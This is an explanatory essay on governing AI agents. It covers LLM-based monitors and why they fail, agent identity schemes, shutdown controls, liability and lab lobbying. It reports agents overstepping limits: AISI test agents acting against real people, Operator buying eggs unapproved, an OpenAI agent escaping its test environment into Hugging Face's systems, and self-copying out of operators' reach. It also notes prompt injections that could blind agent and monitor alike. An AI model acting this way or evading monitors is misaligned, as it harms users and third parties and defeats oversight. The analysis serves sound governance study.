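Few employees will read several thousand words of an agent's records about a taxi fare, so the deployer or the user can set up a monitor to check the records against the user's goals. The monitor may be a simple classifier or a language model that reasons in writing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use language models as monitors, which read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both.

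Taylor and colleagues work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most testing only after it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

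If a vendor uses the same model to read everything an agent writes, its computing bill may double, and the bill rises further if the monitor writes out its own reasoning. A smaller model is cheaper but may be unable to recognise some kinds of misbehaviour. Still, spotting a wrong action may be easier than carrying out the whole task correctly, so a small monitor may do well enough. Shavit and colleagues feared that vendors would cut back on monitoring to undercut one another, which seems likely wherever customers can compare prices but not the quality of the monitors.

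Harmful actions are also rare, which makes even an accurate monitor hard to use. Suppose an agent processes 200 expense claims in a month and takes 50 actions on each, and 10 of those 10,000 actions are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones will catch nine harmful actions and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 8% of its alarms will be real.

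If every alarm halted the agent, false alarms would stop about 40% of claims at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, assuming that false alarms are independent). Employees would complain, and the vendor would be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. If the alarms went to a human reviewer instead, the reviewer would soon learn that about eleven in twelve are false and might start dismissing them unread, much as people approve permission requests without reading them.

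Catching all ten harmful actions would barely improve these odds. Only about 9% of the monitor's alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to nearly half. A vendor that advertises only its monitor's catch rate therefore leaves out the false-alarm rate, which matters most to the people who review the alarms.

The vendor could also send the 109 flagged actions to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm about eight harmful actions and one harmless one. Nearly 90% of the remaining alarms would be real, and the second monitor would need little computing because it would check so few actions. But the number of harmful actions that get through would rise from one to about two.

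However, the assumption that monitors fail independently is doubtful. Two monitors trained in similar ways may overlook the same things. Shavit and colleagues also warn that an input that makes the agent malfunction may do the same to its monitor. A prompt injection could then affect both systems, and nobody would receive an alarm. This is a reason to combine different kinds of monitors. Google's policy engine, for example, uses fixed rules, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way as a model that reads the agent's reasoning.

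A monitor's error rates can also change after the vendor has measured them. An agent that keeps information from earlier sessions may drift from its approved behaviour, so Casper and Mindermann want continuous checks that don't depend on the agent's own reports. New models can also be harder to monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In tests of frontier models before release, Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI sells no agents, so it has less reason than a lab to play the problem down, although a research institute does benefit when its subject seems urgent. Given these findings, a vendor should test its monitor again whenever it changes the underlying model.

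The monitor also needs access to what users do. If the vendor keeps records of expense sessions, a leak could expose employees' movements and medical appointments. Shavit and colleagues add that people may censor themselves when they know someone is watching, even if the monitoring is for their benefit. They also warn that governments could use such monitoring for central control. Users who run the monitor themselves avoid some of these problems, but few employees could set one up, and their employer may want to see the results.

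### Agent identifiers and the people behind them

Sometimes neither the user nor the deployer will prevent harm, most obviously when the user is a criminal who runs an agent to defraud people. Attributability might still deter the criminal, if victims or the police can trace the agent to its user. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information about the user and others who are accountable. The identifier could also name the AI model, any certifications it holds, and the data centre and chip on which it runs. If an agent uses a bank account, the authorities could trace its user through the account.

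Shavit and colleagues would keep identifiers optional in many circumstances, because a universal requirement would make it easy to monitor how people use AI. But third parties could demand one before a high-stakes interaction, such as a payment or a request for private data. A hotel might let an anonymous agent look up room rates but require an identifier before disclosing a guest's bill. Most harmless uses would remain anonymous, and each business would decide how much risk to accept.

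It does nothing for people who never had a chance to ask, such as the victims of a hacker whose agent helped develop the attack. In an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complains that later guidance from NIST also leaves victims dangerously exposed.

An identifier is useless if a criminal can forge or steal it. By 2026 companies had workable ways to check whether a message came from a particular agent service. Casper and Mindermann describe how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to every web request so that the receiving website can verify it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers websites a similar check. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens,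 the digital passes that let software into an account.

A signature of this kind identifies the service but not the user. The hotel can confirm that a request came from ChatGPT agent, but it would need OpenAI's records to learn which customer gave the instruction. Inside a company, it is easier to link an agent's actions to its user. But if an expense agent logs in with an employee's own password, the expense system will record that she filed the claim, even if she never saw it. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, argues that agents should instead show that they are acting on someone's behalf. The record could then list the employee and the agent separately, and show that she had allowed it to submit claims but not to approve them.

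Official standards for this are still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to agents. One candidate is OAuth, which lets people give software limited access to an account and underlies many "log in with Google" buttons. Much of the draft consists of questions for the public, including whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how to issue and revoke its credentials, and how to link its actions to a human's authorisation so that nobody can later deny them.

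Booth and colleagues limit the initial project to agents that organisations run internally, where the organisations have more control. It would cover the expense agent but not a stranger's agent that contacts the hotel, though identification would matter most to the public in the second case. Booth and a co-author, Fisher, have since continued the work in a series of posts on NIST's website. Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation in August, in *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) set out design principles in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

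Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, acknowledged in August that the US government also had no unified way to establish the identity of its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Meanwhile, private bodies are building their own systems. The bodies include GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and FIDO, an industry group that sets login standards, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue* (2026). If these systems don't recognise one another's identifiers, a hotel may have to support several of them or turn away legitimate agents.

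China is planning a more centralised system. Casper and Mindermann report that its internet regulator has called for a national platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and certifications, and that a standards committee has begun work on identity codes for agents. The platform resembles the business register in Shavit and colleagues' analogy, but none of the details Casper and Mindermann list is about the agent's user. It might therefore help the hotel decide whether an agent is genuine, but not help a fraud victim find out who was behind it.

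Permanent registration also doesn't suit the agents that systems now create for a single subtask and delete soon afterwards. Casper and Mindermann expect these agents to need short-lived credentials instead. An investigator could still trace such an agent, but only if its creator keeps a record after the agent is deleted.

### Stopping without leaving a mess

People can use an identifier to find out whom to contact about a misbehaving agent, but the agent may keep doing damage until a person halts it. Shavit and colleagues suggest requiring deployers to ensure users can always shut an agent down gracefully. The user might withdraw one permission or end the whole run. An employee who notices wrong amounts could stop the expense agent from submitting anything but let it finish reading the receipts.

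The paper gives the example of an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent two invitations when the user stops it. If it just halts, two people will expect a meeting that may never take place. The agent should therefore prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that automatically tells the two invitees that the agent has stopped and the meeting may not happen. The script has to run independently because a halted agent can't send the messages itself. Such a script also helps if the agent crashes or loses its internet connection.

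The right fallback changes as the task proceeds. Before the first invitation goes out, there is nothing to undo. After the second, two people need a message, and if the agent has also booked a room, someone has to cancel it. An agent that prepares its fallback only at the start will soon have the wrong one. Shavit and colleagues concede that preparing fallbacks becomes harder as tasks grow more complex, and that some may need a second agent. The user then has to be able to stop the second agent too.

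Later proposals focus more on reversing an agent's actions. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that a person can reverse them together. This would work well for calendar entries but not for an email that someone has already read. Researchers at IBM propose a range of responses, from slowing the agent's use of tools and isolating sensitive resources to shutting it down permanently. The milder responses give an operator an alternative to shutdown when an alarm may be false, as most were in the monitoring example.

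A stop button should also work when the agent is malfunctioning. In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent should not be able to block or tamper with its own shutdown, and that developers or deployers might make graceful shutdown its highest goal. Casper and Mindermann recommend placing the controls outside the agent's reasoning, in the system that runs it, so that stopping it doesn't depend on its cooperation. They present the white paper as saying that agents must be architecturally incapable of interfering, but Shavit and colleagues write only that this "could be" an important principle, and they allow for exceptions such as an agent that is helping in a life-threatening emergency. A suggestion can become a requirement in someone else's summary, so anyone who traces a lab's influence through later documents should check the original.

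Governments have asked for similar controls. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a stop button or a similar procedure, and a Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous operations. One click may not be enough if the agent has delegated part of its work. Suppose the meeting agent has asked one sub-agent to book a room and another to arrange travel. If the user stops only the meeting agent, the sub-agents may keep spending money. Shavit and colleagues want the original user to be able to shut down every sub-agent gracefully, so the system has to keep track of them all and prepare a fallback for each.

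In April 2026 Anthropic said users could intervene at any point while Claude Code carried out an approved plan. But it acknowledged that when several sub-agents work in parallel, their work no longer appears as a single thread of actions, and said it was still exploring how users could understand and steer such work. A user can halt everything without understanding it, but has to know which sub-agent is at fault to stop only the faulty part.

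Some users will not stop a harmful agent because they can't or because they intend the harm. Shavit and colleagues note that the system deployer could stop it, as could whoever operates the data centre or owns the chips. If either could have halted serious, continuing harm and did not, it might bear some of the responsibility. But to act in time, these companies need to know roughly which agents they are running, which brings back the privacy problems of monitoring. A data-centre operator may see only that a customer's computing job is running, so an agent identifier would help it stop one agent without cutting off all of that customer's work.

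Shavit and colleagues also consider automatic shutdowns, like the circuit breakers that suspend trading when share prices fall too far. A sudden influx of jobs from unknown accounts could trigger one. But the influx could equally mean that a new product has become popular, and a false alarm might interrupt thousands of harmless agents. Companies or governments could also abuse the power to stop agents, for instance to police low-stakes activity. The white paper offers no rules for preventing this and does not settle when an outsider, such as the target of a scam, may insist on a shutdown.

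In the worst case, nobody can stop the agent. People may depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be like switching off the electricity grid, or it may have copied itself to computers its operators can't reach. Shavit and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how far model developers, system deployers and users will remain accountable for harm after they lose control. This would give all three a reason to build and demand better controls, provided each knows what share of the damages it would have to pay.

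## Who answers for harm, and what the papers leave out

### The plane ticket to Japan

Shavit and colleagues illustrate the problem of dividing responsibility with a hypothetical AI assistant. A user asks it to buy supplies for baking a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan instead of ordering from a local shop, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

Four parties could have prevented this:

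- The model developer could have made the model more reliable and better at following the user's goals.
- The system deployer could have stopped the agent from acting without explicit approval.
- The user could have refused to let a system with known faults make purchases.
- The airline could have required a human to confirm the booking.

Developers, deployers and users can therefore blame one another, and somebody who could not reasonably have prevented the loss may end up paying for it. Shavit and colleagues propose baseline practices that a prudent party in each role would be expected to follow. A court could then compare each party's conduct with those practices to decide who fell short.

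Suppose the ticket cost $1,200, and the baseline told deployers to require user approval for purchases above $100 and told users to read each request. A deployer that didn't require approval is at fault. If the request showed the price and destination and the user approved it without reading, the user is at fault. If it showed only the words "buy supplies", the deployer is at fault for giving the user too little context. The proposed baseline wouldn't hold the airline responsible in any of these cases, because it covers only the other three parties.

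The comparison can't identify who should answer for the harm if everyone followed the baseline and the agent bought the ticket anyway, perhaps through a malfunction that no test had revealed. Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one person or company should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated. To meet that standard in such cases, the law would need a further rule, such as making the deployer pay regardless of fault.

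A milder version of the case happened in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, gave OpenAI's Operator his grocery logins and asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator ordered the eggs without his permission. They cost $31, according to the headline of the report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements. AARP reports that ChatGPT's later agent mode asks before making a purchase. Blame was easy to assign because OpenAI was both the model developer and the system deployer, and Operator had fallen short of OpenAI's own safeguards. If another company had built the product on OpenAI's model, each company could have blamed the other.

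### Duties the 2023 paper leaves open

A reader can find the duties in a governance paper by noting who has to carry out each practice, how firmly the authors ask for it and what happens if nobody does it. In the white paper, Shavit and colleagues are firmer with deployers and users, who "should thoroughly assess" an agent before use, than with developers, who "could significantly reduce" accidents by setting its defaults. Setting defaults is the only one of the seven practices that falls mainly to the developer. Shavit and colleagues attach no penalty to neglecting any of the practices, since they decline to make strong recommendations on how to structure accountability.

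A charitable explanation for this is that the field was young, and a company that proposed how to divide its own legal liability would have invited suspicion. OpenAI also deploys its own products, so duties on deployers apply to it too. And the right division depends on how the agent is used. Shavit and colleagues suggest that more responsibility may fall on the doctor, as the user, when a hospital uses a diagnostic agent, but that more should perhaps fall on the company when it sells the agent to consumers as a personal diagnostic tool.

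The omissions are harder to excuse because most of them concern the developer. Shavit and colleagues leave out the technical practices for training a capable model that follows its user's goals. They explain that methods were changing too fast to settle on best practices, and that a developer could not guarantee a model's behaviour to the companies that build on it. Both points are reasonable, but a lab controls training more directly than any other part of the process, and the paper covers it only with an open question about which harms are best prevented there.

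The seven practices also lack protection against hijacking. If hidden text on a recipe website had sent the agent to the airline, they would not establish whether the developer should have trained the model to resist such text or the deployer should have kept the agent off unfamiliar sites. Google and Meta addressed the design problem in 2025, but a design rule doesn't settle who is liable when it fails. Because Shavit and colleagues consider their practices insufficient even for 2023 systems, a company that follows all seven can't cite the paper as proof that its agent is safe.

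### Harms with no single culprit

The white paper also describes four indirect harms, which come from many people using agents at once. The first is an adoption race. A software firm may let agents write code without proper checks because it believes a competitor is doing so. If every firm does this, all their code becomes open to attack, although each would have preferred to go slower.

The second is job loss. Agents may take over whole jobs or make workers' skills less scarce, and people without digital skills or access may benefit least. The third is a shift in the balance between attack and defence. Human staff can respond to cyberattacks today partly because the number of human attackers limits how many attacks occur. That limit disappears if agents automate attacks faster than defence, but cheaper automated monitoring could instead give defenders the advantage.

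Correlated failure occurs when many agents built on similar models or data fail together. Shavit and colleagues imagine a loan-approval chatbot that fails 1% of the time, so that a few employees handle about 100 of the 10,000 applications each day. If a shared fault stopped every such chatbot, those employees would face all 10,000. A manager would struggle to justify paying spare staff to prepare for an event that has never happened.

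A court would struggle to decide who was to blame for any of these harms. The software firm dropped its checks because its rivals had, and no lender forced the others to choose similar models. Shavit and colleagues say that baseline practices would help in part, but that society will probably also need industry-wide collaboration and broader measures. They don't assign that work to anyone, and OpenAI itself competes to sell agents.

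Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind later made a more definite proposal. They call for "safety floors", compulsory checks for certain classes of task, such as financial transactions. No company could skip these checks to save time or money. They also want a minimum level of reliability for every user, so that safety is not limited to those who can afford the extra computing.

### Four layers and three requests

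Anthropic's division of an agent into model, harness, tools and environment spreads responsibility further. In the cheesecake case, the model misunderstood the request, the harness may have had no spending limit, the tools included a way to book flights, and the environment may have held a saved credit card. Changing any one of these might have prevented the purchase. The division gives engineers four places to put a safeguard, but it helps a victim less, because several companies may control parts of the same layer.

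Anthropic concludes that security depends on "choices made by every party involved" and urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent. The advice is sound, but it doesn't establish who is liable for the harm when several parties choose badly.

The company also asks industry, standards bodies and governments for help with three things:

- **Shared benchmarks.** Companies test their agents' resistance to prompt injection with their own methods, and nobody independently verifies the results. Common tests would let a buyer compare products.
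- **Evidence sharing.** Anthropic wants other developers to publish how people use their agents and where the agents struggle.
- **Open standards.** These would build security into shared infrastructure once, so that each deployer doesn't have to add it separately. Anthropic's example is its own Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to data and tools, which it has donated to a foundation.

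MCP also shows the limits of the third request, because an open standard secures an ecosystem only if it makes the security features compulsory. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), points out that Anthropic released the protocol without a built-in system for authorising access. Later versions added one but left it optional, so some implementers omit it.

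Anthropic says none of these measures would replace developers' own work, and all three would be useful. But none would make a developer liable for a faulty agent.

### When agents hire other agents

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents delegate. Suppose the user's assistant delegates the shopping to a second agent, which delegates delivery to a third, and the third buys the plane ticket. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. The user would claim against the party behind the first agent, which would claim against the party behind the second, and so on down the chain. A subcontractor's fault would be no excuse, so the user would only have to pursue the party they had dealt with.

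In a long chain, a user can't realistically check every agent, and Tomašev and colleagues fear an "accountability vacuum". They propose a liability firebreak, a point fixed in advance by contract. An agent that reaches it must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. In the cheesecake case, either the assistant's side would have to pay for the ticket, or the assistant would have to ask whether the user wanted to authorise a travel booking, and just asking would probably expose the mistake.

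An AI agent can't pay compensation because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, it has no legal personhood and no assets. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit a financial stake before it starts work, but somebody has to fund the stake, and it may be smaller than the damage. The scheme therefore needs an identifiable person or company behind every agent in the chain.

They also warn against using a human as a "moral crumple zone", someone who has no meaningful control over the outcome and is there only to absorb the liability. Approval gates could easily put people in this position. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a plainly dangerous command. If approval transferred the blame, nearly all the others would have been blamed for something they probably hadn't noticed.

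*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (October 2026), a technical proposal, has a similar weakness. It describes a digital credential that lets a human owner give an agent limited authority, for example to trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The credential expires automatically, and the owner can revoke it early. A credential for $60 of groceries, valid until the evening, would have let the airline refuse the booking. But the scheme also holds the owner accountable, which seems unfair if the fault lies in the model.

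### Liability for those who can prevent harm

Legal scholars have been more willing than the labs to propose who should pay for harm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the "many hands problem", the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contributed to a result. An obvious solution is the law of agency, under which a person is often liable for the wrongs of an agent acting on their behalf, to the extent that they control the agent. Applying this rule naively to AI would reward companies for exercising less control.

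Kolt suggests two other criteria, a party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court could consider who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design and who had the money and expertise to act. In the cheesecake case, the user falls short on all three. The developer has the test results and can retrain the model, while the deployer can add an approval gate within days. Most of the liability would then fall on the developer and the deployer, in proportions that depend on whether the main failure was the misunderstanding or the missing gate.

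Kolt also borrows from the rule that a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule could make companies liable for carelessness in designing, deploying or supervising AI agents. But agency law limits liability to foreseeable harm, so a developer could argue that nobody could have expected a request for cheesecake to end in a flight. Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems whose behaviour is hard to predict.

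Agency law sensibly expects more of an agent with special skills, so a specialised medical or legal agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general one. Kolt warns that wealthy labs could respond by avoiding specialised products and leaving them to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

The airline is a third party, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law also protects third parties, depending largely on what they knew about the agent's relationship with its principal. An airline that can't distinguish an agent from a human customer has no reason to question the booking, but if it knows it is dealing with an agent authorised only to buy groceries, it has a much weaker claim to keep the money.

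Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe systems that could give the airline this information. They compare training an agent to behave well with training drivers, and argue that agents also need equivalents of traffic lights and speed cameras. An airline could offer agents a separate channel with its own rules, including a period for reversing unintended purchases. It could also ask for a certificate stating which tools the agent has and how much autonomy its user has authorised.

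Certificates are only as reliable as the bodies that issue them. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that sites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than sites it hadn't. Tools for reviewing and reversing an agent's actions need less cooperation, since they are useful even if only one company adopts them.

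### Agents that serve their makers

In the cheesecake case, the agent makes a mistake that its user eventually notices. Suppose instead that the agent buys the right ingredients from an expensive shop because the shop pays the deployer a commission. The cake turns out well, and the user never learns that another shop was cheaper. None of OpenAI's seven practices directly addresses this conflict of interest.

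Genasci Smith and colleagues are mainly concerned that an agent may serve the company that provides it rather than the user. Their leading example is Amazon, which in 2025 introduced an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Amazon has an incentive to collect data on those purchases and to favour its own products or advertising partners, and it doesn't tell users how the agent weighs the alternatives. The brief shows that the incentive exists but offers no evidence that the agent has steered anyone to a worse purchase.

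Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, starting in sectors such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent. They could not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They could use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to more. They would also need the user's consent before the agent took certain high-stakes actions.

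They argue that disclosure alone would be too weak, because users can't see the options an agent rejected, and that private lawsuits wouldn't be enough either, because each loss is small and hard to detect. They therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. They think Congress or a regulator would have to create the duty, because existing agency law probably doesn't impose it on a company whose software the user doesn't directly control. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would forbid agents to benefit their provider at the user's expense.

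Loyalty to the user can also go too far. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent should be loyal to its user unless that would break the law, and says that following a developer's own idea of harmlessness could breach that loyalty. Kolt objects to single-minded loyalty because it ignores everyone else. An agent that runs an online shop could serve its owner faithfully while charging some customers unfair prices. The Stanford proposal partly avoids this conflict because it mainly targets companies' commercial gain, which is a poor reason to override a user's interests.

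### Whether the labs push duties downstream

Critics can argue that the labs write papers about shared responsibility while passing most of it to their customers. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar objection, that technology companies' talk of "resilience" may leave people downstream to adjust to risks the companies created.

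The labs' contracts are stronger evidence than their vocabulary. According to the trade publication Reworked, every major provider of AI to businesses disclaims warranties on accuracy and typically limits damages to the previous 12 months' fees. Under that limit, a small firm that pays $30 a month could recover at most $360 of a $1,200 ticket. OpenAI supplies its services "as is", and Microsoft's terms make users responsible for how they use its Copilot assistant's output. *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, adds that a business may bear the whole loss even if it configured the agent correctly. Many of the suppliers in such contracts are software vendors, so labs are not the only companies that pass on the risk.

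The labs can reply that deployers know their own setting best. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes the fullest case for this. A model provider doesn't always know a customer's local regulations, contracts or internal approval process, so it can't easily judge a particular payment or disclosure. Wang warns of "authority without consequence" if providers make such decisions and customers suffer the results. He compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds more support for distributed responsibility than for control by the provider alone. He still thinks providers should control the release of dangerous capabilities. Wang works for a company and promotes a control system he designed, but his point about local knowledge doesn't depend on that system.

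Local knowledge justifies many of the duties in the labs' papers. An employer, for example, knows its own cap on hotel spending, which a lab doesn't. Wang also argues that deployers should decide because they bear the consequences, but they bear them partly because suppliers' contracts shift those consequences onto them. Local knowledge doesn't help with defects in the model. A deployer can't inspect the training that made an agent confuse groceries with air travel, and can't retrain the agent. A fairer division would leave the choice of tools and permissions with deployers and make developers pay for faults that only they could have found or fixed. The disclaimers make it harder to hold developers responsible for those faults.

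Sometimes a developer has no separate deployer or user to blame. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent found weaknesses in its testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agent was behind the attack and promised to work with Hugging Face on the investigation. OpenAI had developed the models and was running the test, so it was developer, deployer and user at once. It would therefore be responsible under a rule that assigns responsibility to whoever knows the setting best.

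Courts may also look beyond how a paper or contract divides duties. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, expects in *Agentic AI Part II* that some plaintiffs will argue an agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails or didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions. A court would then probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. A plaintiff suing OpenAI over an unapproved purchase could point out that in December 2023 the company's own researchers recommended requiring approval for large, irreversible payments.

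## Telling research from lobbying and marketing

A plaintiff who quoted OpenAI's 2023 white paper in court would be treating it as expert advice. A legislator might suspect that the same paper is lobbying, or advertising meant to make OpenAI look responsible. A reader should mainly check whether the claims hold up if the paper is research, who gains from the proposed rule if it is lobbying, and whether the product works as described if it is marketing.

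### What the law counts as lobbying

The U.S. *Lobbying Disclosure Act* defines a "lobbying contact" as a communication to certain federal officials, on a client's behalf, about legislation, regulation, government policy, federal contracts or nominations. The officials include the president, members of Congress and congressional staff. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. The definition excludes articles, publications and other material available to the public.

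OpenAI therefore makes no lobbying contact when it posts a white paper on its website, even if every member of Congress reads it. If an employee emails the paper to a senator's aide and urges the senator to vote for a bill, the email is a contact. The work behind the paper may also count as "lobbying activities", a broader term in the Act that includes research intended, when it is done, for use in contacts. The term would cover a paper that a lab's staff wrote as a handout for meetings with Congress, but probably not one that a colleague happened to take to such a meeting a year later.

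Labs can also influence policy through testimony to congressional committees, comments in public proceedings and replies to published requests for comment, none of which count as lobbying contacts. A person who meets officials repeatedly is not a lobbyist under the Act if lobbying takes up less than 20% of their work for the client over three months. In a quarter with 65 working days, an executive could spend 12 of them lobbying and stay below the threshold.

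The EU defines lobbying more broadly than the US does. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which sets the rules for the EU's lobbying register, covers activities that aim to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, such as preparing position papers and "carrying out research". According to the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, neither the place nor the channel of communication matters, so publishing a paper from San Francisco can qualify. The EU rules therefore cover a white paper that a lab writes to influence EU legislation, although publishing it is not a lobbying contact under US rules. A paper for engineers that has no policy aim falls outside both definitions.

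Joining the EU register is voluntary in principle, but European commissioners and their close advisers may meet only registered lobbyists. The register lists organisations, not documents, so a journalist can check whether a lab has registered but not whether a particular paper counts as lobbying. Both sets of rules also depend partly on the writers' intentions, which outsiders have to infer.

Research tries to find something out and lets others check the result. Lobbying, in the ordinary sense, tries to get officials to adopt a particular rule. Marketing tries to sell a product or, since a lab also needs investors and recruits, the company itself. A paper that makes the company look careful can therefore be marketing even if it never mentions a price. Many documents mix these aims, and a reader can usually only estimate how much of each is present.

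### Seven marks to check

A reader can make that estimate by asking seven questions about a document:

- Who signed it? Named authors risk their own reputations, and a reader can look up their other work.
- Could any of its claims prove wrong? An experiment can test the claim that people stop reading approval requests when there are too many. Nothing can test the claim that AI should benefit everyone.
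- Does it state its limits and leave questions open? Salespeople rarely list the cases in which their product fails.
- How often do the lab's own products appear, and would the argument survive without them?
- Does it ask for specific legislation? A request for a named power or exemption is the clearest sign of lobbying.
- Did outsiders review it before publication? Reviewers can miss errors, but they have less reason than colleagues to let a convenient claim pass.
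- Which department issued it? A research team and a government-relations team answer to different managers and have different measures of success.

The second and fifth questions are probably the most informative, because a company can't easily change the answers without changing its argument. Stated limits are weaker evidence, because modest language is easy to write. A quick check is to cross out every product name and every request to government. If very little remains, the document is mainly marketing or lobbying.

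### The test on four documents

The table applies these marks to OpenAI's white paper, Anthropic's August 2025 framework and two OpenAI policy documents from 2026. It combines authorship and department in one row.

| Mark | OpenAI white paper, December 2023 | Anthropic framework, August 2025 | OpenAI industrial policy, April 2026 | OpenAI federal blueprint, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author and department | Named authors; policy research | The company; "Policy" | The company | "OpenAI"; "Global Affairs" |
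| Claims that could prove wrong | Several, about how people and agents behave | Mostly about product features | Few; mainly hopes for a future economy | Some, about existing laws and institutions |
| Limits and open questions | After every practice | A few | Offered as the start of a conversation | Leaves details to policymakers |
| Own products | GPT-4, as an example | Throughout, with customers | Wider access to AI tools | One, a cybersecurity plan |
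| Specific legislation | None | None | Broad proposals on tax and subsidy | A federal law that overrides state laws |
| Outside review | No journal review; grants for further work | No journal review | No journal review; grants for further work | No journal review; detailed criticism afterwards |
| Main character | Policy research | Guidance and marketing | Advocacy and marketing | Lobbying, in the ordinary sense |

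The white paper does best because later evidence could contradict it. Results from Anthropic and Google later supported its warnings about rubber-stamped approvals and misleading written reasoning. But the paper contains no experiments, so it resembles the work of a think tank more than that of a laboratory, and its suggestions are mostly sensible precautions. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk about the paper for OpenAI's online forum, Shavit (2024) said that the practices "should not surprise anybody", because best practice ought to be familiar to people who build these systems.

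Anthropic's framework is harder to classify. Its five principles would make sense for any company's agents, but Anthropic illustrates them with Claude Code and Claude's connections to other software. Near the start, it also names two customers. Trellix uses Claude to investigate security problems, and Block's non-technical staff use a Claude-based agent to query company data. These examples show that businesses buy the product, but they aren't evidence for any of the principles.

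The product examples have some value as evidence. Anyone with an account can check Anthropic's claim that Claude Code asks before it changes a file, whereas a reader can't test a general statement that agents should respect human control. Anthropic also admits that it hasn't settled how much detail to show people about an agent's work, since too little hides mistakes and too much is overwhelming. A prospective customer can use the framework as a product description, but a legislator should notice that Anthropic chose the examples and that they show the product working well.

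#### The "policymercial" of April 2026

OpenAI's "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" covers the whole economy and contains little about agents. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, published the fullest criticism of it in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (2026). He uses "policymercial" to mean marketing copy presented as policy proposals. His account is hostile, but he ties the charge to particular passages.

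One passage proposes that policymakers help workers start companies by using AI to handle the overheads that usually hold new businesses back. Salvaggio points out that it gives no role to state or federal government, and calls it a product pitch. Another passage, on a "Right to AI", compares access to AI with access to electricity and mentions schools, libraries and underserved communities. It then turns to building energy infrastructure faster, with investment credits and subsidies. Cheaper AI might well benefit schools, but it would also benefit the company that sells it.

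OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI companies and the businesses that use their products. Salvaggio objects that this would tie social programmes to the industry's success. A government whose pension payments depended on AI companies' share prices would have a reason to regulate them lightly. But the fund would also give the public part of the profits, and in the same paper OpenAI calls for higher capital gains taxes, which investors in AI companies would pay. A company would not ask for that in an ordinary advertisement, though it is easy to ask for when no bill is close to passing.

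One recommendation is to create structured ways to gather public input, so that engineers and executives don't define a model's values behind closed doors. Salvaggio's most useful objection is that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow". A reader can apply the same check to any governance paper by marking each recommendation that the lab could carry out alone and finding out whether it has. Some measures only work if competitors adopt them too, because a company that adopts them alone may lose business, but that doesn't obviously apply to public input on a company's own model.

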